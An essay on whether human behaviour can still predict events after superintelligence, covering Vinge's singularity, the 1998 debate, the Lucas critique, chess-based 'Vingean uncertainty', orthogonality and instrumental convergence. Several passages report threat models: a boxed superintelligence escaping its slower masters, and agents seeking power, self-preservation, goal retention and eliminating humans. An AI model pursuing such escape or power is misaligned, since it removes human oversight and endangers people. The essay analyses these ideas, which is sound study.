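# The singularity and the limits of extrapolation: can human behaviour still predict what happens?

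## What the singularity claim says, and what ordinary forecasts assume

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of extremely rapid change marking the transition to superintelligence, an intellect that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar definition of superintelligence, which he concedes is vague (Wilks 2019). Some writers add that nobody could foresee what follows the transition, because every forecasting method relies on a past in which humans were the most intelligent agents. Others answer that human motives, economic incentives and institutions would still help predict events during the transition and perhaps after it.

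Any forecast of whether today's shareholders would still be rich ten years after superintelligence arrives assumes that something stays the same. An optimist might reason that machines will produce far more than people do now, that companies will own the machines, and that shareholders will own the companies. This assumes that courts still enforce share ownership and that companies still control what they own. A pessimist who expects governments to tax the gains away assumes that governments survive and that voters still resent concentrated wealth. Someone who expects the machines to take everything makes no assumptions about courts or voters, but still assumes that resources are useful to an agent with almost any goal. The only way to avoid such assumptions is to decline to answer, which doesn't help a shareholder decide whether to sell.

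Extrapolation means predicting the future by assuming that a past regularity will continue. Every answer above except the refusal involves some extrapolation, so the disagreement is mostly about which regularities would continue, and for how long.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through Ulam's obituary of his fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The sentence before that passage, which later writers seldom quote, concerns motives. Von Neumann feared that humanity might lose its curiosity about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

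Von Neumann himself used history to forecast. Ulam describes how an encyclopaedic knowledge of the past shaped his friend's view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of the guesses von Neumann made this way about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting, proved right. After 1945, using the same method, he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical causes, perhaps under the influence of game theory. This is weak evidence about the method, since it is a friend's recollection of one man's record.

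The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next faster. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Of the later machines, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", but he thought people would probably construct the first one in their own image.

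Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, turned the idea into a claim about prediction. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a magazine piece the following year, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gave the definition that most later writers cite: "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from von Neumann's, which he read as being about ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, the essential thing was the creation of minds greater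 than human ones, after which the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

Vinge's own paper relies heavily on extrapolation. He bases his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades, and his confidence that the singularity will happen, if it can happen at all, on human competitiveness. He argues that progress would continue even if governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding it merely lets someone else get it first. He therefore trusts a trend and a motive up to the singularity but not beyond it. This is consistent, but it depends heavily on there being such a threshold and on the assumption that the old regularities all fail there together.

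### Three claims under one word

By the late 1990s people were using "singularity" to mean several things. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) tried to make the term more precise by inviting 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. One of the thirteen, Bostrom, separated three claims in a contribution that Tyler quotes in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast at some point. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that people can predict nothing past a certain time, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

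Any of these can hold without the others. For example, very fast change doesn't require minds better than human ones. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" can be copied. One way to copy it would be an emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and feels as the original did. A billion copies of a good engineer could transform an economy even if none of them were cleverer than the engineer.

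Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a toy model of an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, and eventually passes X without speeding up. Observers would probably still report a sudden leap, because people discriminate finely between levels of intelligence near their own and poorly between levels far below it. A bottleneck, meaning a slow or scarce input that limits the whole process, might also prevent acceleration. For example, a superintelligent chemist would still have to wait two years for the results of a two-year clinical trial.

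The future could become unpredictable without either rapid change or superintelligence. If humanity lost interest in science, as von Neumann worried it might, that would be enough to upset a long forecast. Even rapid change and superintelligence together would not necessarily make the future unpredictable, since people who knew a machine's goal might foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because it discouraged them from thinking about what comes afterwards.

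Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers on the singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that improving on human intelligence would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, which builds on Good's work, is that improving intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away, carrying machines far past human ability before physical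 limits stop them.

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 denies both that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable and that they would speed progress up beyond the curve. The strong form of the first school, Accelerating Change, relies most heavily on extrapolation. Only the strong form of Event Horizon rules out forecasting altogether. A reader therefore can't tell from the sentence "the singularity is coming" whether the speaker has great confidence in trends or none.

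Confusion over what "singularity" means has persisted. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers uses the word to mean the intelligence explosion. According to AISafety.info, an introductory resource, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much.

The singularity claim should not be read as a prediction of infinite progress. Writers sometimes describe the change as "arbitrarily rapid", and certain growth formulas reach infinity at a finite date, but Sandberg found few if any authors who think infinite progress plausible. In his 1998 replies, Vinge denied that his singularity implies that anything becomes infinite, and conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. He meant a point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence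 Explosions*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, adds that a feedback loop can produce truly singular growth only if the time taken to complete each loop rapidly approaches zero.

The infinity is an idealisation, but the formula may still fit the data well for a long time before it stops applying. Sandberg quotes a passage according to which singularities do not exist in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A regime change is a change in the process that generates events, so regularities measured before it may not hold after it. Forecasters can work with the singularity claim if it is read as a claim about regime change.

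Tyler objects to the word "singularity" on the grounds that prediction doesn't break down at one particular moment, because some things are unpredictable over a few seconds and others are highly predictable over billions of years. If he is right, asking whether "the future" is predictable after superintelligence is too coarse, and we would need to ask about each regularity separately.

### What a forecaster holds fixed

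To make a business-as-usual assumption is to assume that some feature of today's world will stay as it is. Forecasters make four kinds of these assumptions, usually several at once and often without stating them.

The most visible assumption, and probably the most fragile, is that trends continue. Vinge's hardware curve relies on it, as does an investor who expects shares to return about as much over the next decade as they did over the last few. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarks that observers in earlier epochs might have thought it preposterous for the world economy to double several times within one lifespan. People now regard that as normal, but the growth rate a forecaster today would call "business as usual" exists because an older trend broke.

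A forecaster may instead assume that motives stay the same. Such a forecast relies on human dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to want or do certain things in given circumstances, such as seeking status or favouring kin. For example, someone might predict that parents who grow rich from AI will try to pass the fortune to their children. That prediction involves no growth rate and would hold even if every economic trend failed, as long as parents still wanted to provide for their children.

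Ordinary forecasts also assume that institutions persist. A share is a claim on a company, and it has value because courts, registries and police uphold that claim. A revolution can void every share in a country without changing how much the former owners want money. Since institutions can change while motives stay the same, a forecast that relies on both can fail if either one changes.

The assumption that humans remain the actors is the easiest to overlook, since it has held throughout recorded history. Any forecast of wages, elections or wars assumes that the workers, voters and commanders are people. Vinge challenged this assumption, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he is right, human dispositions could survive the transition intact and still predict very little, because humans would no longer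 decide what happens.

### When a regularity fails and the motive beneath it persists

Economists faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, and their diagnosis helps show how the four kinds of assumption are connected. Post-war figures had shown that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Many economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In a 1976 paper, Robert Lucas explained why the pattern would break down once a government tried to exploit it.

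A simplified textbook equation shows the reasoning. Write u for the unemployment rate, u* for the rate that prevails when inflation surprises nobody, π for inflation and πᵉ for the inflation people expect. Then

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ),

where a is a positive number. When prices rise faster than workers expected at the time they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheap for employers, who hire more of it. Suppose u* is 5 per cent, a is one half, and everybody expects inflation of 2 per cent. If the government engineers 6 per cent, the surprise is 4 points and unemployment falls to 3 per cent. But workers notice. Once they expect 6 per cent they bargain for wages to match, the surprise disappears, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent with inflation still at 6.

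The old pattern was real, and a model built on it could forecast well as long as policy stayed the same. It failed when policy changed, because the pattern had depended on expectations that the new policy altered, even though workers still wanted purchasing power and employers still wanted profit. According to Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), Lucas concluded that reliable policy analysis must start from "deep parameters", meaning the tastes, technology and resource constraints under which people make decisions. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, shows what this could mean in practice. It simulates new monetary policies in existing models of the American economy and lets expectations respond, assuming that people form them rationally.

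This is encouraging for a forecaster facing superintelligence, because even when a trend breaks, it may be possible to find the motive that produced it and work out what the same motive would produce in new circumstances. But according to the Uneasy Money essay, the New Classical models, which economists built to escape the critique, are subject to it as well. Calling a parameter "deep" still assumes business as usual, at the level of motives instead of trends.

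Superintelligence would also be a harsher test than a change in monetary policy. More or less by definition, it would change two of Lucas's three deep parameters by transforming technology and loosening many resource constraints. The third is tastes, and superintelligence would introduce new agents whose tastes might not resemble human ones, whereas the workers and employers in Lucas's example were the same people throughout.

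Four positions on whether human behaviour could still predict what happens rest on different judgements about what would stay fixed. Vinge and his followers hold that nobody can foresee the world after superintelligence, because minds greater than human ones would be shaping it. Others, prominently Bostrom and Yudkowsky, hold that outcomes would follow from the goals of the most capable agents, human or not. Hanson and others expect economics and much of human nature to still apply, even in a world full of machine minds. A fourth group expects people and institutions to keep change slow enough for ordinary forecasting to keep up.

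## The view that the future past superintelligence cannot be foreseen

Vinge did not set out his 1993 argument step by step, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human minds made human history, so the models people forecast with are models of what human minds do.
2. Once minds much greater than human ones exist, they will make most of what happens next.
3. A lesser mind cannot model a much greater one.
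4. Past that point, therefore, people must discard their old models.

A model in this sense can be anything from an economist's equations to a shopkeeper's feel for what customers will put up with. Few people would dispute that human minds made human history, but it is less obvious that superhuman minds would make what follows. People might keep such machines locked up and use only their answers, as the engineer Eric Drexler had suggested. Vinge thought this impractical, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would escape within some years, measured in the prisoner's own time.

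The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that a lesser mind cannot model a much greater one. The prisoner in the house doesn't illustrate this premise, because the prisoner is only a fast human. Vinge called a machine of that kind "weakly" superhuman, and used a dog to explain what "strong" superhumanity would add. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. His argument concerns strongly superhuman minds, so it has little force if every future superhuman mind is a sped-up copy of a human one.

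### The goldfish and the opaque wall

Vinge supported the premise mainly with comparisons to animals. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes one in which a time machine brings Mark Twain to 1997. Someone could explain to Twain how the world works within a day or two, and Vinge thought he would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". In a later interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge said that events after the singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

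These comparisons are about understanding rather than prediction. Twain, who died in 1910, could not have predicted the world of 1997, although by Vinge's account he could have understood it. A goldfish fed at six every evening can learn to expect food then without understanding anything about why it comes. So even if humans stood to superintelligence as goldfish stand to humans, they might still be able to predict some things about it.

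Vinge also drew evidence from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had once felt free to set their stories millions of years ahead. By 1993, he reported, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, and not only galactic ones, now seemed to belong to whoever came after humanity. The *Reason* interview opens with the same contrast between earlier and later writers. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* books and Frank Herbert's *Dune* put recognisable people thousands of years in the future, whereas many leading writers of the 2000s were unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead.

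In his novels, Vinge worked around this limit on foresight. Some follow people who escaped the transformation. *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into zones, some of which limit how far technology can advance. Broderick (2012), himself a science-fiction writer, remarks that the limit rarely stops his colleagues from writing, since they can at least tell stories about the period leading up to superintelligence.

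The wall is weaker evidence than it looks, because novelists need things that forecasters don't. A novel needs characters whose wants a reader can share, and it needs to show how they spend their days. A demographer can estimate the population of Nigeria in 2080 without being able to describe daily life there. In *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post, Sullivan (1998) drew a similar distinction. He noted that science-fiction writers expect to be wrong about how things turn out, and that nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898 either, but that Vinge was worried about being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Sullivan thought that people could imagine a great many possibilities for the world after superintelligence, and could also predict some limits on it.

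### Vinge's own forecasts

Vinge based his forecast that competition would defeat any ban on automation on human motives, and he did the same when he argued that nobody would succeed in making a superhuman machine safe with built-in rules. Any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the dangerous versions. In the 1997 interview that More reprints, he added that if laws against the singularity guaranteed anything, it was that the countries passing them would lose. In 1998 he imagined two nations racing to superintelligence, each convinced that the first to reach it would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, the race comes down to its last few hours, and both sides take very big risks.

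These forecasts rely on rivalry and fear, and Vinge applied them to a period when technology would already be changing faster than ever. Much of what people want to forecast, such as who builds the first superintelligence and how careful they are, falls within that period.

Vinge also guessed at what comes after it. In an essay attached to his 1998 replies, he called the later era "beyond human knowing", because the main players would be like gods to us, and then described it by analogy with bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across what would count as species in other creatures, so a solution that loses out today can still be used later. Corporations merge and split, and other firms can pick up what a failed one knew. Vinge expected something similar of a worldwide network of superhuman minds. They might join to work on a very hard problem and then break up into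 "smaller souls", some perhaps only human in size.

The essay and the closing pages of the 1993 paper contain a better argument for unforeseeability than the goldfish comparison, because it identifies a particular assumption and explains why it would fail. Vinge expected that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and would be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. Most models of human behaviour rely on counts of individuals, such as voters in an election forecast or workers in a wage forecast. If one mind can become ten thousand and then one again within a day, a forecaster no longer knows what to count. Vinge thought the same change would upset traditional ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, lasting minds joined by narrow channels. That he could explain this in a few paragraphs suggests that people can understand at least some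 of what would be strange about such minds.

### The 1998 exchange

Most commentators in Hanson's symposium on Vinge's concept of the singularity accepted that someone could build a machine with a human-level mind, but objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge wrote that most people who heard the idea had instead doubted that anyone could build such a machine.

Hanson, an economist, disputed Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds lie along a single scale of intelligence and that none can comprehend another far above it. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of understanding anything in the abstract. Animals have impressive particular skills but very little ability to generalise from their experience or pass it on. Human ancestors, however, acquired general language. Our best theories of language, logic and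 computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. Humans are in the general category, and they also have sciences of mind to help them. A society can also understand and run systems too complicated for any one of its members. Hanson therefore thought that our view of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than ending at a wall.

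Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but a view like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that a superhuman might be built like a human brain, where most activity takes place outside awareness. Its self-aware part would be no deeper than a person's, but its decisions would be guided by an immensely larger unconscious. Such a creature would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

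Hanson's distinction between general and restricted minds answers the goldfish comparison only if no second distinction of this kind separates superintelligences from humans. Sullivan argued that none does, because "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". In the theory of computation, a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can act as such a machine. If a superintelligence is a computer program, then a person could in principle follow every step of it.

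The condition about time and memory matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a forecast has to arrive before the event. Sullivan compared a human studying a superintelligence to an early personal-computer chip trying to break codes that a far more powerful chip generates and changes every day. The old chip might eventually break a code, but its answer would be out of date. Sullivan counted this as understanding, and perhaps it is, but it would come too late to be useful for prediction.

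Bostrom objected that Vinge's claim of unpredictability is very strong, since it means that people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, however hard they try. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not predict what any present action would lead to. Vinge plainly did think there was a reason to try. In 1993 he wrote that people, as the initiators, were free to set initial conditions that made things "less inimical", though he compared the task to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear. In 1998 he added that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

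Bostrom's point doesn't show that the strong claim is false, since the future might be impossible to steer however much people want to. Leitl (1998), writing in the same mailing-list thread as Sullivan, worried instead about overconfidence. He warned that believing in useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth gives people the illusion that they can plan sensibly. That warning is fair, but anyone who works to make the transition safer already assumes that some actions make some outcomes more likely, and so implicitly rejects the strong claim.

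Another participant, Dan Clemmensen, defended an absolute version of that claim. Hanson quoted him as saying that it was impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action by a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably had no idea how to work out a black hole's temperature either, although other people could do it. He offered his own paper, which made mathematical predictions about life after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998) found it well reasoned, but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how the superintelligence would be built and what its goals would be.

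Clemmensen was right that such predictions need assumptions about motives, but that doesn't mean every possibility deserves the same weight. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in his contribution to the symposium that an event is partly predictable whenever people have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but it was reasonable to think his victory very likely. Nielsen added that physics and computer science already set limits that would bind even a superintelligence, such as the apparent impossibility of sending signals faster than light. Vinge accepted that some clearly stated goals are unattainable. But when Nielsen asked whether one could say much about social, political and economic institutions after superintelligence, he answered that he wasn't sure.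 Physical limits such as the speed of light don't help much in predicting, for example, what will happen to shareholders.

### Finney's insects

After the written comments and replies, the discussion moved to the Extropians email list, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued with Vinge and each other for two weeks. Hal Finney took up the popular comparison that posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. People usually infer from it that humans could understand nothing about posthumans. Finney pointed out that this inference is sloppy, because insects may not understand anything at all. To make the comparison work, one has to replace "understanding" with something insects do have.

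Finney suggested that butterflies have a model of the world built into their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, and behaves differently when it is hungry or needs rest. He thought this model works about as well on humans as on everything else. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including people, and this is a successful prediction because people do sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have benefited from living close to humans without understanding what humans are doing. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about posthumans, while most posthuman thought remained far beyond them.

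This is the most useful of the animal comparisons because it addresses what a limited mind can predict, while the goldfish comparison only shows what such a mind can't understand. But it is less reassuring than Finney made it sound. A butterfly's instincts help it escape a child with a net, but not a farmer ploughing up or spraying the meadow, which matters far more to the butterflies living there. Insects have also had a very long time to adapt to large animals through natural selection, whereas people would be meeting superintelligence for the first time. Unlike insects, though, people can reason about a threat they have never met.

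Choosing a better animal for the analogy seems unlikely to settle the question. Yudkowsky (1998) complained that, apart from arguments about how a specific AI would work, the debate consisted of "battling analogies", which he considered basically unresolvable.

### What was left of the claim

By the end of the exchange, Vinge was defending the modest claim that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found this hard to object to. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though it puzzled him that Vinge still liked to use the word, and he moved on to their disagreement about how fast the change would come. Nine days later, he complained on the list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

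Another participant had suggested that the limit of foresight is a horizon, which recedes as people approach it because they become more intelligent on the way. In his last post, Vinge also conceded that someone who became greater than human would see it like that. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected this change to be larger than the earlier technological horizons, which the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with. He thought it would be more like an embryo turning into a child. If he was right, whether the future can be foreseen depends on the observer. Someone forecasting a year before superintelligence, with the help of very capable machines, might see much that an unaided person today cannot.

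Vinge repeated the strong claim, that the other side of the transformation is unknowable, in a later talk about futures without a singularity (summarised by Brand in *Non-Singularity scenarios*). Vinge had admitted in 1998 that he was relying on intuition for this. So there is little argument for the version of his view that would rule out forecasting, and a lot of forecasting is still possible under the version he could defend.

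### Three ways of failing to foresee

The computer scientist Nick Szabo questioned what was new about an unpredictable future. If a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is a constant singularity, and so is most of the weather. A commenter on his essay replied that people can predict a lot about both. Shares have tended to rise over the long run, with occasional violent swings, and scientists who disagree about global warming differ by a few degrees, not a thousand. Another commenter thought the singularity was more like the arrival of language, which no one living before it could have foreseen. Szabo answered that few people in the 1440s imagined a society where most people could read, and that such unexpected changes have been happening for a very long time.

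Szabo and his critics were talking about different failures. Someone may fail to predict details, such as tomorrow's share prices, or broad outcomes, such as whether shares will be worth more in thirty years. Someone may also fail to imagine what life would be like, as a person in the 1440s would have failed to imagine a town full of readers. One of these failures can happen without the others. Climate scientists can predict a warmer century without knowing whether it will rain on a given day, and a person blind from birth can predict when the sun will set without knowing what a sunset looks like.

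Vinge's argument makes it almost certain that people would fail to predict the details of what a superintelligence would do. Anyone who could say exactly which drug a much better chemist would design would already have designed it. Szabo is right that this problem is not new, since people already face it on a smaller scale with human rivals, but superintelligence would extend it to almost everything.

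The argument also supports fairly well the claim that people cannot imagine what this future would be like, provided the new minds are strongly superhuman. People have no experience, for example, of merging with a colleague for the length of a project. Bostrom rejected the strong claim but allowed that people might know in the abstract how posthumans would arrange the world and still have no intuitive grasp of what living in it would be like. The argument would be much weaker support for this claim if superhuman minds turned out to be fast humans or humans with remarkable intuition.

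Most forecasters care about broad outcomes, such as whether humans will survive and who will own what. Even if people cannot model a superhuman mind, it doesn't follow that they cannot predict these outcomes. Vinge's argument needs the further premise that every such outcome depends on the parts of superhuman thought that people can't follow. He never argued for this premise, and his own forecasts about networks of merging minds suggest that he didn't consistently believe it.

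He does give forecasters a reason to stop relying on the historical record alone. Someone who predicts that property rights will survive superintelligence because they survived wars and industrial revolutions needs a separate reason to think the new minds would uphold them.

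## The view that outcomes follow from the goals of the most capable agents

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares agree with Vinge that human history is a poor guide to a world run by superintelligences, but not that such a world would therefore be unforeseeable. They think a forecaster should ask what the most capable agents want instead of what people usually do. If a superintelligence wants the world to be a certain way, and is far better than everyone else at getting what it wants, the world will probably end up that way.

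### Naming the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a chess engine, Stockfish 17, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An ordinary player can't predict the engine's moves, because anyone who could would play at least as well as it does. But the same player can easily predict who will win. The Event Horizon school, as Yudkowsky described it, starts from the same inability to predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and infers its strong claim of absolute unpredictability. The chess example shows that this doesn't follow, because the outcome of the game is still predictable.

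The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, puts a number on the forecast. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games that could mean 98 wins and two draws. Nothing in the formula refers to openings or tactics. As Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, only the gap matters in theory, whatever the absolute ratings. An engine rated 3,600 should do as well against a grandmaster rated 2,800 as a club player rated 1,800 does against a beginner rated 1,000.

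Yudkowsky calls this combination of confidence about the result and ignorance of the path "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more capable, observers become less sure of its next action and more sure of where its actions will lead. He compares it to riding with a friend who is driving to the airport in a foreign city. The passenger can't predict the turns but knows the destination.

A person can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that will produce that ending. The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down a probability for every legal option, and that RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes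 a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one. Your prediction of the result takes into account that Deep Blue selects its moves for their consequences, which your probabilities for individual moves leave out. This gap between predicting the result and predicting the moves would disappear for a player who could calculate every line to the end, and it doesn't exist in noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

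The chess example counters the claim that nobody can predict anything about a greater mind. How much it helps with forecasting the world depends on how far the world meets the conditions that chess does.

One condition for this view is that the most capable agent has a large lead. Yudkowsky overstates what Deep Blue's programmers knew when he writes that they could predict its final victory by inspecting its code. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2, and won the rematch a year later by only 3½–2½. The programmers knew that it was trying to win, but not whether it would. Ratings make such forecasts possible, but they summarise past games, so even the forecast about Stockfish relies on extrapolation. Superintelligence has no record of past results to extrapolate from. Chess also starts with equal armies, and a grandmaster who starts with a king and three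 pawns will lose to a club player. People would begin with nearly all the world's resources, so a forecaster has to judge whether the machine's lead in ability would outweigh that advantage.

Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine every move a strong program might make, but knows that it won't knock over the board. Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. This probably strengthens the forecast that the more capable side will win, since it has more ways to do so, and weakens any forecast that a particular barrier will hold. Some processes, however, are impossible for any mind to predict. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown about 240 million times, so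 an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball bounces off. A superintelligence could do no better unless it could nudge the ball along the way. The chess analogy therefore works better for outcomes an agent can keep correcting, as a driver does when steering, than for those it must determine with a single action.

The most important condition is that everyone knows Stockfish's goal. Suppose spectators think an engine is equally likely to be playing ordinary chess or a giveaway version, in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Even if the engine has a 99 per cent chance of achieving its goal, they should put the chance of an ordinary victory at only about a half. Making the engine stronger wouldn't help them. Similarly, a forecaster could infer very little about the outcome from a superintelligence's abilities without some knowledge of its goals.

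### Replacing human nature

When we don't know what a particular person wants, we assume they want what people generally want. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this would be a mistake with machines because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, so an extremely intelligent machine could want almost anything.

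Yudkowsky argues for this by describing how to build such a machine. He starts with a system that is good at answering the purely factual question of which actions would lead to the most paperclips. If someone connects its answers to machinery that carries out those actions, the result is an agent that pursues paperclips. Improving the answers makes the agent more capable without changing what it pursues. The agent wouldn't change its goal to one people find more sensible, since that would lead to fewer paperclips.

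This is a fairly convincing argument that such minds are possible, but it leaves open which minds people are likely to build. Bostrom himself wrote in 1998 that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to make park benches. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, likewise accepts that training a machine for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire. A forecaster who accepts orthogonality therefore can't assume that machines will have humanlike goals, and orthogonality doesn't help predict which goals they will have.

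The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to fill this gap. It holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Yudkowsky compares an agent that wants an intergalactic civilisation of beings leading good lives with one that wants to fill space with giant cheesecakes. Both need matter and energy, and both would do better if they were more intelligent. Bostrom lists five shared means: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Later writers have often grouped these under the term "power".

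Together, the two theses allow a forecast with almost no knowledge of the machine's goals. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. Humans might be threats, and they are made of atoms it could use. If it eliminated them, who owns which shares would no longer matter. Critics have objected to drawing such a large conclusion from so little information, and several philosophers have recently examined how much of it follows.

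### How much an unknown agent would share with others

Gallow points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims, that it might be useful for an agent to have resources and that it might be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

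Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit with a model that represents an agent's desires as a number for every way the world could turn out. He draws these numbers at random, independently of one another and symmetrically around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, however the acts differ. Gallow does find some biases in more complicated choices. If we also assume that the numbers follow a bell curve, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. It also tends to keep its desires and to prefer acts that lead to more choices later.

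The last of these is the closest to power-seeking. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. An agent with random desires has a one-in-ten chance of liking the first prize best, so nine times in ten it waits. This looks like a preference for keeping options open, which many people would count as a form of power. But Gallow also imagines a game in which the agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the bias favours playing. A bias towards having more choices is therefore not the same as a bias towards survival. Gallow adds that a bias can make something more likely without making it likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

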